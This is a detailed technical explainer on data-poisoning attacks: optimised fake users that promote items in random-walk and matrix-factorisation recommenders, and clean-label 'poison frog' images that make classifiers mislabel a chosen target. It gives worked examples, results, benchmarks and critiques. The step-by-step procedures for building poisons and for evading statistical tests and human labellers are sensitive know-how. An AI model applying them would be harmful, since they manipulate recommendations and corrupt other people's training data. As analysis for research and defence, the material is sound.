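Each line adds up the ways a walker can reach a node. For example, a walker can reach B only from v, and a walker at v that does not restart moves to B with probability 5/(5+w). For w = 3, the solution is 0.455 for u, 0.353 for A, 0.134 for v and 0.058 for B, which add up to 1.

| Weight w on item A | Chance of going from A to v | Chance of going from v to B | Score of B | Slope of B's score |
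|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fake user | – | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.042 | +0.0210 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.058 | +0.0014 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.057 | −0.0016 |

(The chances in the table apply to a walker who does not restart.)

Without the fake user, no path leads from u to B, so B's score is 0. Increasing w sends more walkers from A to v, but also sends more of the walkers at v back to A instead of on to B. B's score peaks at 0.059 when w is about 3.6. This value is inside the permitted range, whereas the best poison in the earlier example of poisoning an average was always at the edge.

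A single trip from u through A and v to B is most likely at w = 5. The best value of w is lower because walkers make repeated trips. A walker who steps back from A to u soon returns to A and has another chance to reach v, and one who steps back from B to v may go to B again. Both detours are more common when w is small.

Here any positive w puts B on u's list, because B is the only item that u hasn't rated. In a real system B competes with thousands of other items, so the size of its score matters.

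### From the hit ratio to a gradient

Fang and colleagues measure success by the hit ratio, HR@N, the share of normal users whose top-N lists include the target item t. With a budget of m fake users and n filler items each, the attacker solves

```
maximise over the fake users' ratings:    HR@N of item t

subject to:    at most n + 1 ratings per fake user
               every rating is a whole number from 0 to 5
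```

where 0 means no rating. This formulation applies to any recommender, but finding the exact best solution is computationally intractable. The ratings are whole numbers, and the hit ratio changes only when the target enters or leaves somebody's list. Like the error count in the SVM attack, it is flat almost everywhere, so the attacker replaces it with a smooth loss. For a normal user u with list L_u, the loss is

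```
l_u  =  sum over items i in L_u of  g(p_ui − p_ut)

where   g(x)  =  1 / (1 + exp(−x/b))
```

p_ui is the score of listed item i for user u and p_ut is the target's. If the two are equal, g is 0.5. With the width b set to 0.01, as in the experiments, g is 0.73 when the listed item leads by 0.01 and 0.27 when the target leads by 0.01. As b shrinks towards 0, g becomes a step, and the loss counts the listed items that still outrank the target.

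Backstrom and Leskovec had compared this function, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney loss, with two others for ranking friend suggestions. Gradient descent lowered all three losses, but only this one improved the rankings much beyond those of an ordinary random walk.

The width seems large for the new purpose. With α at 0.3, the items together hold about 41% of the probability, so an average item among the 1,682 films in one of the team's datasets has a score of about 0.0002. Films near the top of a list score higher, but most gaps between scores are probably far below 0.01. Over such small gaps g is nearly a straight line, so the loss mostly measures the target's total shortfall in score, which only loosely reflects the number of hits. Backstrom and Leskovec rescaled the candidate items' scores before applying the loss, but Fang and colleagues do not mention this step.

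The attacker also relaxes the ratings of a new fake user v from whole numbers to continuous weights w_vi, one for each item i, and solves

```
minimise over w_v:    ‖w_v‖²  +  λ × (sum of l_u over all users u in S)

subject to:    0 ≤ w_vi ≤ 5
```

S is the set of normal users who have not rated the target, and λ sets how much their losses count. The squared penalty replaces the limit on the number of ratings. As in ridge regression, it shrinks weights without setting them to zero, so the attacker still has to cut the list to n items afterwards.

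Gradient descent on this objective needs the effect of each weight on each user's scores. Differentiating the fixed-point equation gives

```
∂p_u/∂w_vi  =  (1 − α) (∂Qᵀ/∂w_vi) p_u  +  (1 − α) Qᵀ (∂p_u/∂w_vi)
```

The first term describes how walkers at the fake user and at item i are immediately rerouted. The second describes how that change spreads through the rest of the graph. The unknown derivative appears on both sides, as p did in the original equation. The attacker can again find it by iteration, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − α. In the example above, this derivative is the slope in the last column of the table. It is positive at w = 3 and negative at w = 5, so a search from either value moves towards 3.6.

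This attack also uses implicit differentiation, but a random walk has no groups of support vectors whose membership might change, and its scores vary smoothly with the weights. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) criticise the attack in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* for using only a partial derivative, which ignores the effect of fake data on the model's trained parameters. This matters for trained recommenders, but a random walk has no trained parameters.

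### Building the fake users one at a time

The full attack adds fake users in sequence:

1. Take the current graph, including any fake users already added.
2. Find the new user's weights by projected gradient descent: take a small step against the gradient, then reset any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 5 to 5, and repeat.
3. Give the target item 5 stars.
4. Choose the n items with the largest weights as filler items.
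5. For each filler item, draw a rating from a normal distribution fitted to the real users' ratings of that item, and turn it into a whole number.
6. Add the fake user to the graph and start again for the next one.

As in the SVM attack with several poisoning points, the attacker never goes back to improve the earlier ones.

The fifth step discards most of what the optimisation computed, because it uses the weights to choose which items a fake user rates but not how many stars to give them. In the example, the attacker would find that 3.6 is the best weight for item A, then replace it with a random draw around A's average rating. A draw of 1 star would reduce B's score from 0.059 to 0.042. Fang and colleagues give two reasons for sampling: the weights are only approximate, and typical ratings make a fake user similar to more real users. The second reason applies better to a recommender that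 searches for similar users than to one that uses a random walk, where a rating matters only as the weight of an edge. Fang and colleagues report no comparison with a version that keeps the computed weights.

The sampling makes the experiments easier to interpret. The average attack draws its ratings from the same distributions but chooses its filler items at random. Any difference between the two attacks therefore comes from the choice of filler items.

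### What takes the place of a validation set

The attacker scores each fake user on the recommendation lists of the normal users in S. These lists serve the same purpose as the validation set in the SVM attack because they belong to people the attacker wants to affect but does not control.

The normal users' ratings are already in the graph, so nothing is held out as it would be for a validation set. The lists also have no correct answers. The loss depends only on how the target ranks against the listed items, so it falls by the same amount whether or not a user would enjoy the target. An attack could succeed completely with a product that everyone likes. The attacker also *minimises* this loss, and reversing its sign would give a measure of promotion, not of error. "Maximising validation loss" therefore does not describe this attack, although the attacker does optimise the result of a computation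 on poisoned data.

Fang and colleagues also measure the final hit ratio on normal users whose lists guided the attack. In the SVM experiments, such a test would have overstated the damage, because the attacker wanted to cause errors on new images. An attacker who promotes a product may care only about existing users, so the lack of a separate test set matters less here. The results don't measure how well the promotion would work on people who join later.

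### What the choice of filler items adds

The team tested the attack on two public datasets. MovieLens 100K has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings. Amazon Instant Video has 5,073 users, 10,843 items and 48,843 ratings. Each fake user rated ten filler items and the target. The attacker knew the algorithm, the restart probability of 0.3 and all the ratings. The team ran each attack on ten randomly chosen targets and averaged the hit ratios, then did the same for ten unpopular targets with at most five ratings each. The table shows HR@10 for the unpopular targets.

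| Fake users as a share of normal users | MovieLens, average attack | MovieLens, optimised | Video, random attack | Video, average attack | Video, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0137 | 0.0148 | 0.0285 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0317 | 0.0323 | 0.0576 |
| 3% | 0 | 0.0104 | 0.1323 | 0.1358 | 0.1727 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.0131 | 0.2500 | 0.2554 | 0.2845 |

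The paper's best-known result is that adding 1% fake users can get an item recommended to about 580 times as many people. On the Video dataset, the share of users who are recommended the item rises from 0.0001 to 0.0576, or from less than one user to about 290. The baseline has only one significant digit, so the true ratio could be between about 400 and 1,000. More importantly, the random attack with the same number of fake users reaches 0.0317, which is 317 times the baseline by the same calculation. Choosing the filler items by optimisation instead of at random multiplies the result by 1.8.

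The optimised attack with 0.5% fake users reaches 0.0285, almost as much as the random attack with 1%, so at these small budgets the attacker needs only a little over half as many accounts. The optimised attack's advantage over the average attack shrinks as the budget grows, from 93% at the smallest budget to 11% at the largest.

On MovieLens the optimisation matters much more. The random, average and bandwagon attacks never got an unpopular film onto any user's list at any budget. Another baseline, adapted from an attack on systems that recommend items often viewed together, reached a hit ratio of 0.0027 with 5% fake users, compared with 0.0131 for the optimised attack. But the effects are small in absolute terms. Every user is recommended ten of 1,682 films, so the average film has a hit ratio of about 0.006. With 1% fake users, the optimised attack raised an unpopular film to 0.0042, still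 below average.

Fang and colleagues suggest that Video is easier to attack because its ratings are sparser, so a fake user can more easily resemble many real ones. The number of fake ratings relative to real ones probably also contributes. An item in Video has 4.5 ratings on average, so 51 fake users (1% of the users) who each give it 5 stars make it unusually well connected, whatever else they rate. A film in MovieLens has 59 ratings on average, and 1% of the users is only 9 accounts, which have an effect only if they also rate the right films.

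The paper also emphasises that the gains are larger for unpopular targets than for random ones, which is true in relative terms because unpopular items start so close to zero. In absolute terms, random targets gained slightly more. With 1% fake users on Video, their hit ratio rose from 0.0019 to 0.0625.

The optimised attack has its greatest relative advantage near the top of the list. With 3% fake users promoting random MovieLens films, it put the target first for 0.24% of users, while every baseline scored zero. It put the target in the top 20 for 2.43% of users, compared with 1.12% for the best baseline. Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the ranking loss.

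Adding filler items did not reliably raise the hit ratio. It fell on MovieLens as fake users rated more of them, and rose unevenly on Video. The paper does not explain why, but the worked example suggests that each extra filler item gives walkers a new way to reach the fake user and also a new way to leave without visiting the target. Since the algorithm always fills all n places, it includes filler items that do more harm than good.

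The bandwagon baseline was weaker than its name suggests. The bandwagon attack of Mobasher and colleagues uses items that many people have rated. Fang and colleagues instead gave each fake user one filler item with a high average rating, such as 5 stars, and nine random ones. An average of exactly 5 is most common among items with very few ratings, so the fake users may not have been connected to any popular items. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the optimised attack's advantage would remain over a baseline that simply chose popular items.

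Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *IndirectAD* that a budget of 1% of users means 10,000 fake accounts on a platform with a million users. Their attack on trained recommenders links the target to an intermediate item that is easier to promote. With fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users, it put the target on 0.38% of top-20 lists in an Amazon books dataset, while the comparable baseline had no effect.

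### When the attacker does not know the system

In a grey-box test, the attacker knew that the system used a random walk but not its restart probability, and assumed 0.3 while the real value varied. The hit ratio was highest when the real value was 0.3 and lower when it was above or below that. Fang and colleagues report that the attack remained much more effective than the simpler baseline attacks, but they compare it with baseline results measured at 0.3, so the comparison does not show how well the baselines would have done at other values.

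In the black-box test, the attacker designed the fake users to attack a random-walk recommender, but the real system used matrix factorisation, which gives each user and item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the inner product of the two lists. The table shows HR@10 for random targets.

| Fake users as a share of normal users | MovieLens, random attack | MovieLens, optimised | Video, random attack | Video, optimised |
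|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 0.0336 | 0.0340 |
| 1% | 0.0125 | 0.0124 | 0.4142 | 0.4158 |
| 3% | 0.0144 | 0.0169 | 0.5771 | 0.5767 |
| 5% | 0.0198 | 0.0226 | 0.5884 | 0.5852 |

On Video, the target reached more than 41% of normal users' lists with 1% fake users, compared with 6% in the white-box test, where the attacker knew the system. But the random attack did just as well. The gap between 0.4158 and 0.4142 is too small to mean much as an average over ten targets, and the optimised attack did slightly worse than the random one with larger budgets. On MovieLens, the optimised attack had no advantage at 1% and a lead of about 15% at the two largest budgets.

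The Video results support a narrower conclusion than Fang and colleagues' claim that their attack transfers to matrix factorisation. The random attack was not designed for either system but succeeded equally, so optimising the choice of filler items contributed almost nothing there. Fang and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this: the fake users give the target a dense set of high ratings, so matrix factorisation recommends it widely. Doubling the fake users from 0.5% to 1% multiplied the hit ratio by 12, while replacing random filler items with optimised ones changed it by less than 2%.

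Optimisation therefore helped most when the attacker knew the system, had few accounts and faced a dense set of ratings. Comparing the attack only with an unattacked system would have made optimisation seem responsible for an effect that came mostly from the five-star ratings.

### An earlier attack on matrix factorisation

An attacker who knows that a system uses matrix factorisation can optimise against it directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this two years earlier in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. Matrix factorisation does train parameters, by minimising the squared error on known ratings plus a penalty on large parameter values, so the attack has a true inner problem. Li and colleagues differentiate the conditions that hold at the end of training, a technique they credit the SVM attack with pioneering. Their gradient is approximate because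 it treats the normal users' parameters as unaffected by the fake ratings, although training adjusts all the parameters together.

The attacker can choose between two objectives or combine them. The integrity objective is the sum of the predicted ratings of chosen items, which the attacker raises to promote the items or lowers to demote them. The availability objective is the total squared change in the predictions for items that users have not rated. It resembles a validation loss, but it compares the poisoned system's predictions with those of the clean system rather than with users' true opinions. An attacker can also promote an item while subtracting the availability term, which keeps the other recommendations nearly unchanged and makes the attack harder to notice.

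The simpler version of the attack picks each fake user's items at random and optimises the ratings, whereas the later attack by Fang and colleagues optimises the choice of items and samples the ratings. On a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings, the simpler version disturbed the predictions more than fake users with random items and random ratings did.

Fake users who rate random items are easy to notice, because real people rate popular films far more often than obscure ones, and a statistical test distinguished these fake users from normal ones. Li and colleagues therefore built a second version that starts from typical ratings, adds random noise to each gradient step and pulls the fake ratings back towards normal behaviour. It did slightly less damage but still beat the random fake users, and the same test could not tell its fake users from real ones.

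## Clean-label poison frogs: changing the label of one image

Li and colleagues disguised their fake users to evade a statistical test. Shafahi and colleagues designed poison images to get past a person who looks at each training image and labels it. Their attacker wants the trained network to mislabel one particular image, and computes the poison without training any model.

### Making two images collide

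A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers from the second-to-last layer are the image's features, written f(x). The final layer is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Two images with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same scores, even if they look different to a person.

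The attacker picks a target instance t, for example an airplane from the test set, and a base instance b from the class they want the network to choose instead, for example a frog. They then solve

```
minimise over x:    ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²  +  β ‖x − b‖²
```

The first term is small when x has the features of the airplane, and the second is small when x has the pixels of the frog. The constant β sets the weight of the second term. The solution is the poison, and the match between its features and the airplane's is called a feature collision.

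A labeller sees a frog and labels the image "frog". A network trained only on clean data would classify the same image as an airplane, because it has an airplane's features. A network that trains on the poisoned image has to change to fit the label, and may then classify the real airplane as a frog too.

The algorithm starts at x = b and alternates between two steps:

```
forward step:     x̂  =  x  −  λ × (gradient of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² with respect to x)
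backward step:    x  =  (x̂ + λβ b) / (1 + λβ)
```

The forward step changes the pixels slightly, by an amount that depends on the step size λ, to bring the image's features closer to the target's. The backward step takes a weighted average of the result and the base image, which makes the picture look more like the original frog again.

The attacker computes no validation loss and simulates no retraining. The function f stays fixed, so the gradient is just the derivative of a network's output with respect to its input, which any deep-learning library can compute. The attacker doesn't need the training data because they do not appear in the objective, whereas the SVM attack needed them to update the classifier after every change to the poison. However, the attacker has to assume that the victim's training will respond to the poison as expected.

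### A collision worked out by hand

Take an "image" with a single pixel x and a network with a single feature, f(x) = 10x. The base is 0, the target's feature is 1, and β is 1. The attacker minimises (10x − 1)² + x². Setting the slope to zero gives

```
20 (10x − 1)  +  2x  =  0,    so    x  =  10/101
```

The pixel moves by about 0.1, while the feature moves by about 0.99, almost all the way to the target. A small change to the pixel is enough for the collision because the feature is very sensitive to the pixel. With f(x) = x, the best x would be 0.5, and the feature would move only halfway to the target.

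With λ = 0.004, three rounds of the algorithm bring x to 0.080, then 0.096, then 0.099. It converges to 20/201, slightly above 10/101, because the printed backward step corresponds to a penalty of β/2 rather than β. The difference hardly matters, since the attacker tunes β until the picture looks right.

The one-pixel case is misleading because only x = 0.1 has a feature of exactly 1, so the poison has almost become the target. This need not happen with more pixels. Suppose f(x) = 10x₁ + x₂, with the base at (0, 0) and the target at (0, 1). The best poison is about (0.098, 0.010), which is 0.1 from the base and almost 1 from the target, yet its feature is again 0.99. A real image has thousands of pixels, so the attacker has many ways to change the features without making the picture look like the target.

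### One poison against a frozen network

In transfer learning, a developer takes a trained network, freezes all its layers except the last, and trains that layer on a new task. This works well with little data. Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and retrained its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each.

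The team removed test images that also appeared in the training data, which left 698 dogs and 401 fish. Each of these 1,099 images served once as the target. For each target, the attacker made one poison from a test image of the other class and added it to the 1,800 clean training images. The team then trained the last layer from random starting weights.

The attack succeeded all 1,099 times, and the retrained network gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Test accuracy was 99.5% without poison, and the attack lowered it by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at most. A fall of 0.2% is about two images out of 1,099, so a developer who monitored accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

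The team then replaced the penalty on pixel changes with a hard limit, so that no colour value could move by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The success rate was still 100%, and it also stayed at 100% for 100 random targets when the team added cats as a third class.

To see how the attack worked, the team measured the angle between the last layer's weights with and without the poison. The decision boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average, a large change for one image in 1,801 to cause, and most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the training data. Accuracy probably stayed high because the features have 2,048 dimensions, and the boundary can turn in many of them without crossing any clean images.

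Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had attacked the same kind of dog-and-fish classifier a year earlier and succeeded on 57% of targets with one poison image. Their method more closely resembles the SVM attack. It estimates how changing a training image would affect the trained model's loss on the target, alters the image to raise that loss, and retrains the model after every step.

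Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% with this 57%, but the two attacks worked under different limits. Koh and Liang altered one of the 1,800 existing training images so slightly that every colour value still rounded to the same 8-bit number, which means saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase the change. With two altered images, their attack succeeded on 77% of targets, and with ten it succeeded on all but one of 591. Even the stricter version of poison frogs allows changes of two whole colour levels, and it adds a new image instead of altering an existing one. The gap between 57% and 100% therefore reflects the looser limit as well as the better method, and neither experiment separates their effects.

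### Why the poison always gets its label

The last layer has 2,048 weights, one for each feature, and 1,801 training examples. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit every label. Training therefore puts the poison on the side of the boundary that matches its label, instead of leaving it misclassified as an outlier. Shafahi and colleagues attribute their perfect score to this and warn that such a score is not generally possible in transfer learning. For the attack to succeed, the target must also lie close enough to the poison in feature space.

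They extend the argument to three classes by counting three sets of 2,048 weights against 2,700 clean images. This count is too generous, because each image's correct class has to outscore two others, so each image imposes two conditions rather than one. A perfect fit is therefore not guaranteed, although the team found one in every run.

### Retraining every layer

Developers can also retrain the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues call this end-to-end training and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using a reduced version of AlexNet, an early image network. They started from a network already trained on the clean data and trained all its layers for ten more passes with the poison included.

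The attack failed with a single poison image. On the clean network, the poison frog's features overlapped with the airplane's as closely as before. After retraining, however, the poison was grouped with the frogs again, the airplane stayed with the other airplanes, and the decision boundary had not moved. The poison had exploited flaws in the network's early layers, which retraining corrected.

The two-pixel example shows how this can happen. The poison relies on the first pixel, which the feature 10x₁ + x₂ weights heavily. If retraining changes the feature to x₂ alone, the poison's feature value drops from 0.99 to 0.01, close to the base's, while the target's stays at 1. The objective does not account for this change in f.

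The attacker therefore needs poisons that retraining cannot separate from the target so easily. The team's solution, which they call watermarking, is to blend a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

```
b  ←  γ t  +  (1 − γ) b
```

With γ = 0.3, the new base is a frog overlaid with the airplane at 30% opacity. In the two-pixel example, the base moves to (0, 0.3). If retraining discards the first pixel, the poison keeps a feature of about 0.31 and no longer returns all the way to the original base's feature.

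The attacker also uses 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. If all 50 came from the same frog, the network could fit them during retraining just by learning to recognise that frog. With different bases, the poisons have little in common except that they are all frogs and all carry a trace of the airplane.

With 50 poisons at 30% opacity, about 0.1% of the training data, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird image as a dog. The team counted an attack as successful only if the network picked the attacker's class, so other wrong classes didn't count. The success rate rose as the team increased the number of poisons from 1 to 70, and it was lower at 20% opacity.

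The attacker can also choose an easy target. Among airplanes that the clean network classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 with the lowest confidence, compared with 53% of random airplanes. The figure for random targets comes from only 30 trials, so chance alone could plausibly explain the gap.

The attack works differently in end-to-end training than on a frozen network. A frozen network's features cannot change, so the boundary rotates to include the poison and the target. In end-to-end training, the boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree, even when the attack succeeded, and the target moved in feature space instead. All 50 poisons contain traces of the target airplane and are labelled "frog", so retraining moves those traces towards the frogs, and the airplane moves with them.

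The team tested the attack on one airplane without the varied bases, then without the overlay, then without the optimisation, and it failed each time. One target is too few to show how often each ingredient matters, and the team gives no success rate for overlays without optimisation. A simpler method, using 50 frogs with an airplane faintly visible in each, may account for part of the effect, as with the fake users who simply gave a product five stars.

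### Whether a 30% overlay is clean-label

At 30% opacity, the overlay can shift a colour value by up to 76 levels out of 255, compared with 2 in the strict version of the frozen-network attack. Shafahi and colleagues argue that such images still qualify as clean-label because the overlay is often hard to recognise on small CIFAR-10 pictures and an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still write "frog". At 50% the overlay becomes noticeable. Their main point is that a labeller sees one picture at a time and does not know what to look for, whereas readers of the paper see the target next to a row of poisons.

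*Poison Frogs!* acknowledges that the frog images do not always look clean, and that the dog images made to attack birds look better. It also suggests a less visible way to plant the target. An attacker could place the airplane in the sky behind the frog, or add Bob to group photographs that include Alice so that a face recogniser mistakes him for her.

This defence holds if clean-label means only that an honest labeller would choose the same label. It is much weaker if the image must also look untouched, since a labeller can label the picture "frog" and still report that something is wrong with it. The team did not test the defence on actual labellers under either definition.

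Later studies did, but for much smaller changes. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which the team had poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of images with flipped labels. When an attack had altered only the pixels, they missed more than 86% of the poisons, barely better than the 90% expected from random guessing. The pixel-only attacks included a backdoor built on feature collision, but not poison frogs.

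*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to reward models, which learn from people's choices between two images and then guide the training of image generators. The altered images stayed within 8 colour levels of the originals. In a blind study of 120 pairs with three annotators each, people preferred the altered image, as the attacker intended, in about 92% of pairs. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people will accept small, optimised changes, but they do not show that people would accept a faint but visible image of an airplane.

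### Tests under common conditions

By 2021 researchers had published several clean-label attacks but had tested each one differently. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared them using the same tests. Tom Goldstein, who worked on this paper, also worked on the original poison frogs paper. For feature collision, the team first repeated the end-to-end experiment with 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, but chose the classes, target and starting network at random for each of 100 trials. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, more often than in 2018, possibly because the team retrained for twice as long. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

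| Set-up | Success rate of feature collision |
|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% |
| Standard training, with random crops and flips of the training images | 51% |
| Transfer learning with separate data for the two stages | 16% |
| No colour value may change by more than 8 levels | 7% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, instead of AlexNet | 4% |
| Poisons made for AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% |

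The third row corrects a weakness in the original end-to-end experiment. In that experiment, the network had already trained on the same CIFAR-10 images before the poison was added, so the attacker had to be able to tamper with the data for the last few passes only. In the corrected version, the network first trains on CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs.

Mirroring the target image was enough to defeat the attack in most trials, because the attack changes the label of a particular image rather than of the person or thing in it. This limits what the attack could do outside a computer. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could control how a face recogniser identifies a chosen person, but each new photograph of that person would be a different image.

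Schwarzschild and colleagues also set up a common benchmark that tests every attack on the same networks and targets, with the same budget, and lets no colour value change by more than 8 levels. The attacker controls 25 of 2,500 training images in the CIFAR-10 transfer test, and 500 of 50,000 in the test with training from scratch.

| Benchmark test | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning, attacker knows the network | 22% | 49% |
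| Transfer learning, attacker does not know the network | 7% | 2% |
| Training from scratch | 1.3% | 4% |

Bullseye Polytope, a later attack that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons, scored 85% and 100% on the two tests in the first row. Feature collision improved with more poisons, though, and its score in the CIFAR-10 transfer test rose from 22% with 25 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. But the training set contains only 250 images of each class, so using 250 poisons means altering every image in the base class, which few attackers could do. In a Google Images search for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any class.

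In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the low scores and showed how much they depend on the target. They trained clean networks many times and recorded how consistently the networks classified each test image correctly during training. They then repeated the transfer test on the most and least consistent images. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the consistent images and 28.4% of the inconsistent ones, although the fully trained clean networks classified all of them correctly. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. These results support the 2018 finding about outlier airplanes far better than the original trials could. They also mean that an average over random targets describes neither group well.

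Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested how the limit on colour changes affects attack success, with 500 poisons and an attacker who knew the network. Without any defence, feature collision succeeded in 3 of 20 trials at 8 levels, 5 of 20 at 16 and 7 of 20 at 22, so the increase rests on only a few successes. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in at least 19 of 20 at every level.

These scores are surprisingly low given that all 1,099 attacks succeeded on dogs and fish, where the victim also trained only the last layer and the attacker also knew the network. The size of the pictures is a more likely cause than the limit on colour changes or a poorly fitted last layer. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values for the attacker to adjust, far fewer than an ImageNet photograph, which makes a close collision harder to reach. The higher score on TinyImageNet, whose pictures have four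 times as many pixels, fits this explanation, but the attacker there also had ten times as many poisons. The limit on colour changes cannot be the reason, because the original attack still succeeded every time with a limit of 2. The last layer also seems to have fitted its data well, since ResNet-18 fitted 99.98% of its training images in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 transfer test when none were poisoned.

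## What the three attacks share, and when retraining can be left out

Shafahi and colleagues' poison frogs attack never simulates retraining, yet it succeeded on every dog and fish image. The attacks on the support vector machine and the recommender recalculate the system's response after each change to the poison. All three attacks fit one general form, which shows what the poison frogs attack omits. An attacker can safely leave out retraining when a system that fits the poison must also produce the result the attacker wants.

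### One form for the three attacks

Let z be the poison and s the state of the system, meaning the numbers it computes from its data and then uses to produce outputs. The attacker solves

```
optimise over z:    A(s*(z))

where s*(z) satisfies:    G(s*, z) = 0
```

A is the objective that the attacker maximises or minimises. G is a list of equations that hold once the system has finished its computation, as many as there are numbers in s. In the earlier example of poisoning an average, the state was the prediction θ and the equation was p − 10θ = 0.

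If the attacker changes z slightly, the state changes too, but the equations must still hold. The total change in G is therefore zero:

```
(dG/ds) (ds*/dz)  +  dG/dz  =  0

so    ds*/dz  =  −(dG/ds)⁻¹ (dG/dz)
```

For the average, dG/ds is −10 and dG/dz is 1, which gives 1/10 as before. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) states that this step is valid when G is continuously differentiable and dG/ds is an invertible square matrix. The method used to find the state does not matter, so the paper's software can differentiate the output of any solver once the user has written down G.

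For the SVM, the state consists of the bias and the dual variables of the margin support vectors, and G contains the two optimality conditions that Biggio and colleagues differentiate. The general formula then gives their linear system.

For the recommender, the state is the vector p of stationary probabilities for one user. Blondel and colleagues treat a fixed-point equation as a special case, in which G is the right-hand side minus the left:

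```
G(p, w)  =  (1 − α) Qᵀ p  +  α e_u  −  p

dp/dw_vi  =  (1 − α) (I − (1 − α) Qᵀ)⁻¹ (dQᵀ/dw_vi) p
```

I is the identity matrix. Fang and colleagues compute the same derivative iteratively. The attacks on the SVM and the graph recommender therefore share their central calculation, although only the SVM is trained.

The recommender is the easier of the two to differentiate. With a restart probability of 0.3, each column of (1 − α)Qᵀ sums to 0.7, which guarantees that the inverse exists. The exception is a fake user with no ratings, whose transition probabilities are undefined. For an SVM, the inverse may not exist. Blondel and colleagues also write G for problems with constraints, without assuming in advance which constraints are active. For an SVM, their version requires the product of two factors to equal zero. One factor is a training point's distance from its margin line, and the other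 is the distance of its dual variable from its limit. If both factors are zero, the product stays at zero to first order however they change, so the equation no longer determines the response and the matrix has no inverse. This happens at h = 1 in the four-point example, which is the attacker's best position.

Both objectives also depend on the poison directly. The SVM's score contains the poison's own kernel term, and the recommender attack has a penalty on the fake user's weights. The full slope is therefore

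```
dA/dz  =  (direct effect of z)  −  (dA/ds) (dG/ds)⁻¹ (dG/dz)
```

The order of multiplication affects how much computation is needed. Blondel and colleagues point out that the first two factors in the last term are the same for every variable in z, so the attacker can combine them by solving one linear system and reuse the result. Fang and colleagues' equation has a separate unknown vector for each pair of user and item, which makes about 1.6 million vectors per gradient step on MovieLens 100K. Multiplying from the left would require at most one vector per user, or 943.

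The dog-and-fish attack fits the same form. The state is the new last layer, G is the slope of the training loss with the poison included, and A is the loss on the target, computed as if its label were the base class. Koh and Liang estimate the derivative ds*/dz. Shafahi and colleagues omit it, and in some cases it does not exist. If the classes are separable and training puts no penalty on large weights, scaling up the weights of a separating classifier always lowers the usual logarithmic loss, so no finite weights satisfy G = 0 and there is no solution to differentiate.

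### When a collision can replace retraining

Suppose the features f are frozen and the new last layer has two classes. It gives an image x the score w·f(x) + b, which is positive for the base class and negative for the target's true class. The same w and b apply to the poison p and the target t, so

```
score(p) − score(t)  =  w · (f(p) − f(t))

|score(p) − score(t)|  ≤  ‖w‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖
```

The second line holds because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the poison's score is positive and exceeds this bound, the target's score must be positive too, so the target takes the poison's label.

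Shafahi and colleagues stopped adjusting a poison once its features were less than 3 units from the target's, which was the smallest distance between any two training images. Suppose that the new layer has ‖w‖ = 0.5 and gives the poison a score of 2, which is its margin. (These two values are only illustrative.)

| Feature distance | Largest possible difference in score | Lowest possible score for the target | Label change guaranteed? |
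|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 8 | 4 | −2 | No |

Dividing the margin by ‖w‖ shows that the poison is 4 units from the decision boundary, so any target within 4 units of the poison is on the same side. Longer training does not help the attacker if it only scales up the scores, because the margin and ‖w‖ grow in proportion and the distance stays the same.

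The attacker can measure the feature distance in advance, but not the margin or ‖w‖, which depend on the training data. The closer the collision, the smaller the margin the attacker needs, and at a distance of zero any positive margin is enough.

The developer's training then lowers the poison's loss, because the poison is in the training set, and the target's loss falls with it. With the logarithmic loss, a score of 2 on the correct side gives the poison a loss of log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. The target's loss, measured as if it belonged to the base class, is then at most 0.47. If the clean classifier had given the target a score of −3, that loss would have been 3.05. If the collision were perfect, the attacker's objective would be one of the terms that the developer minimises. In the SVM attack, the attacker's and developer's goals conflict, so the attacker has to calculate how training will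 respond.

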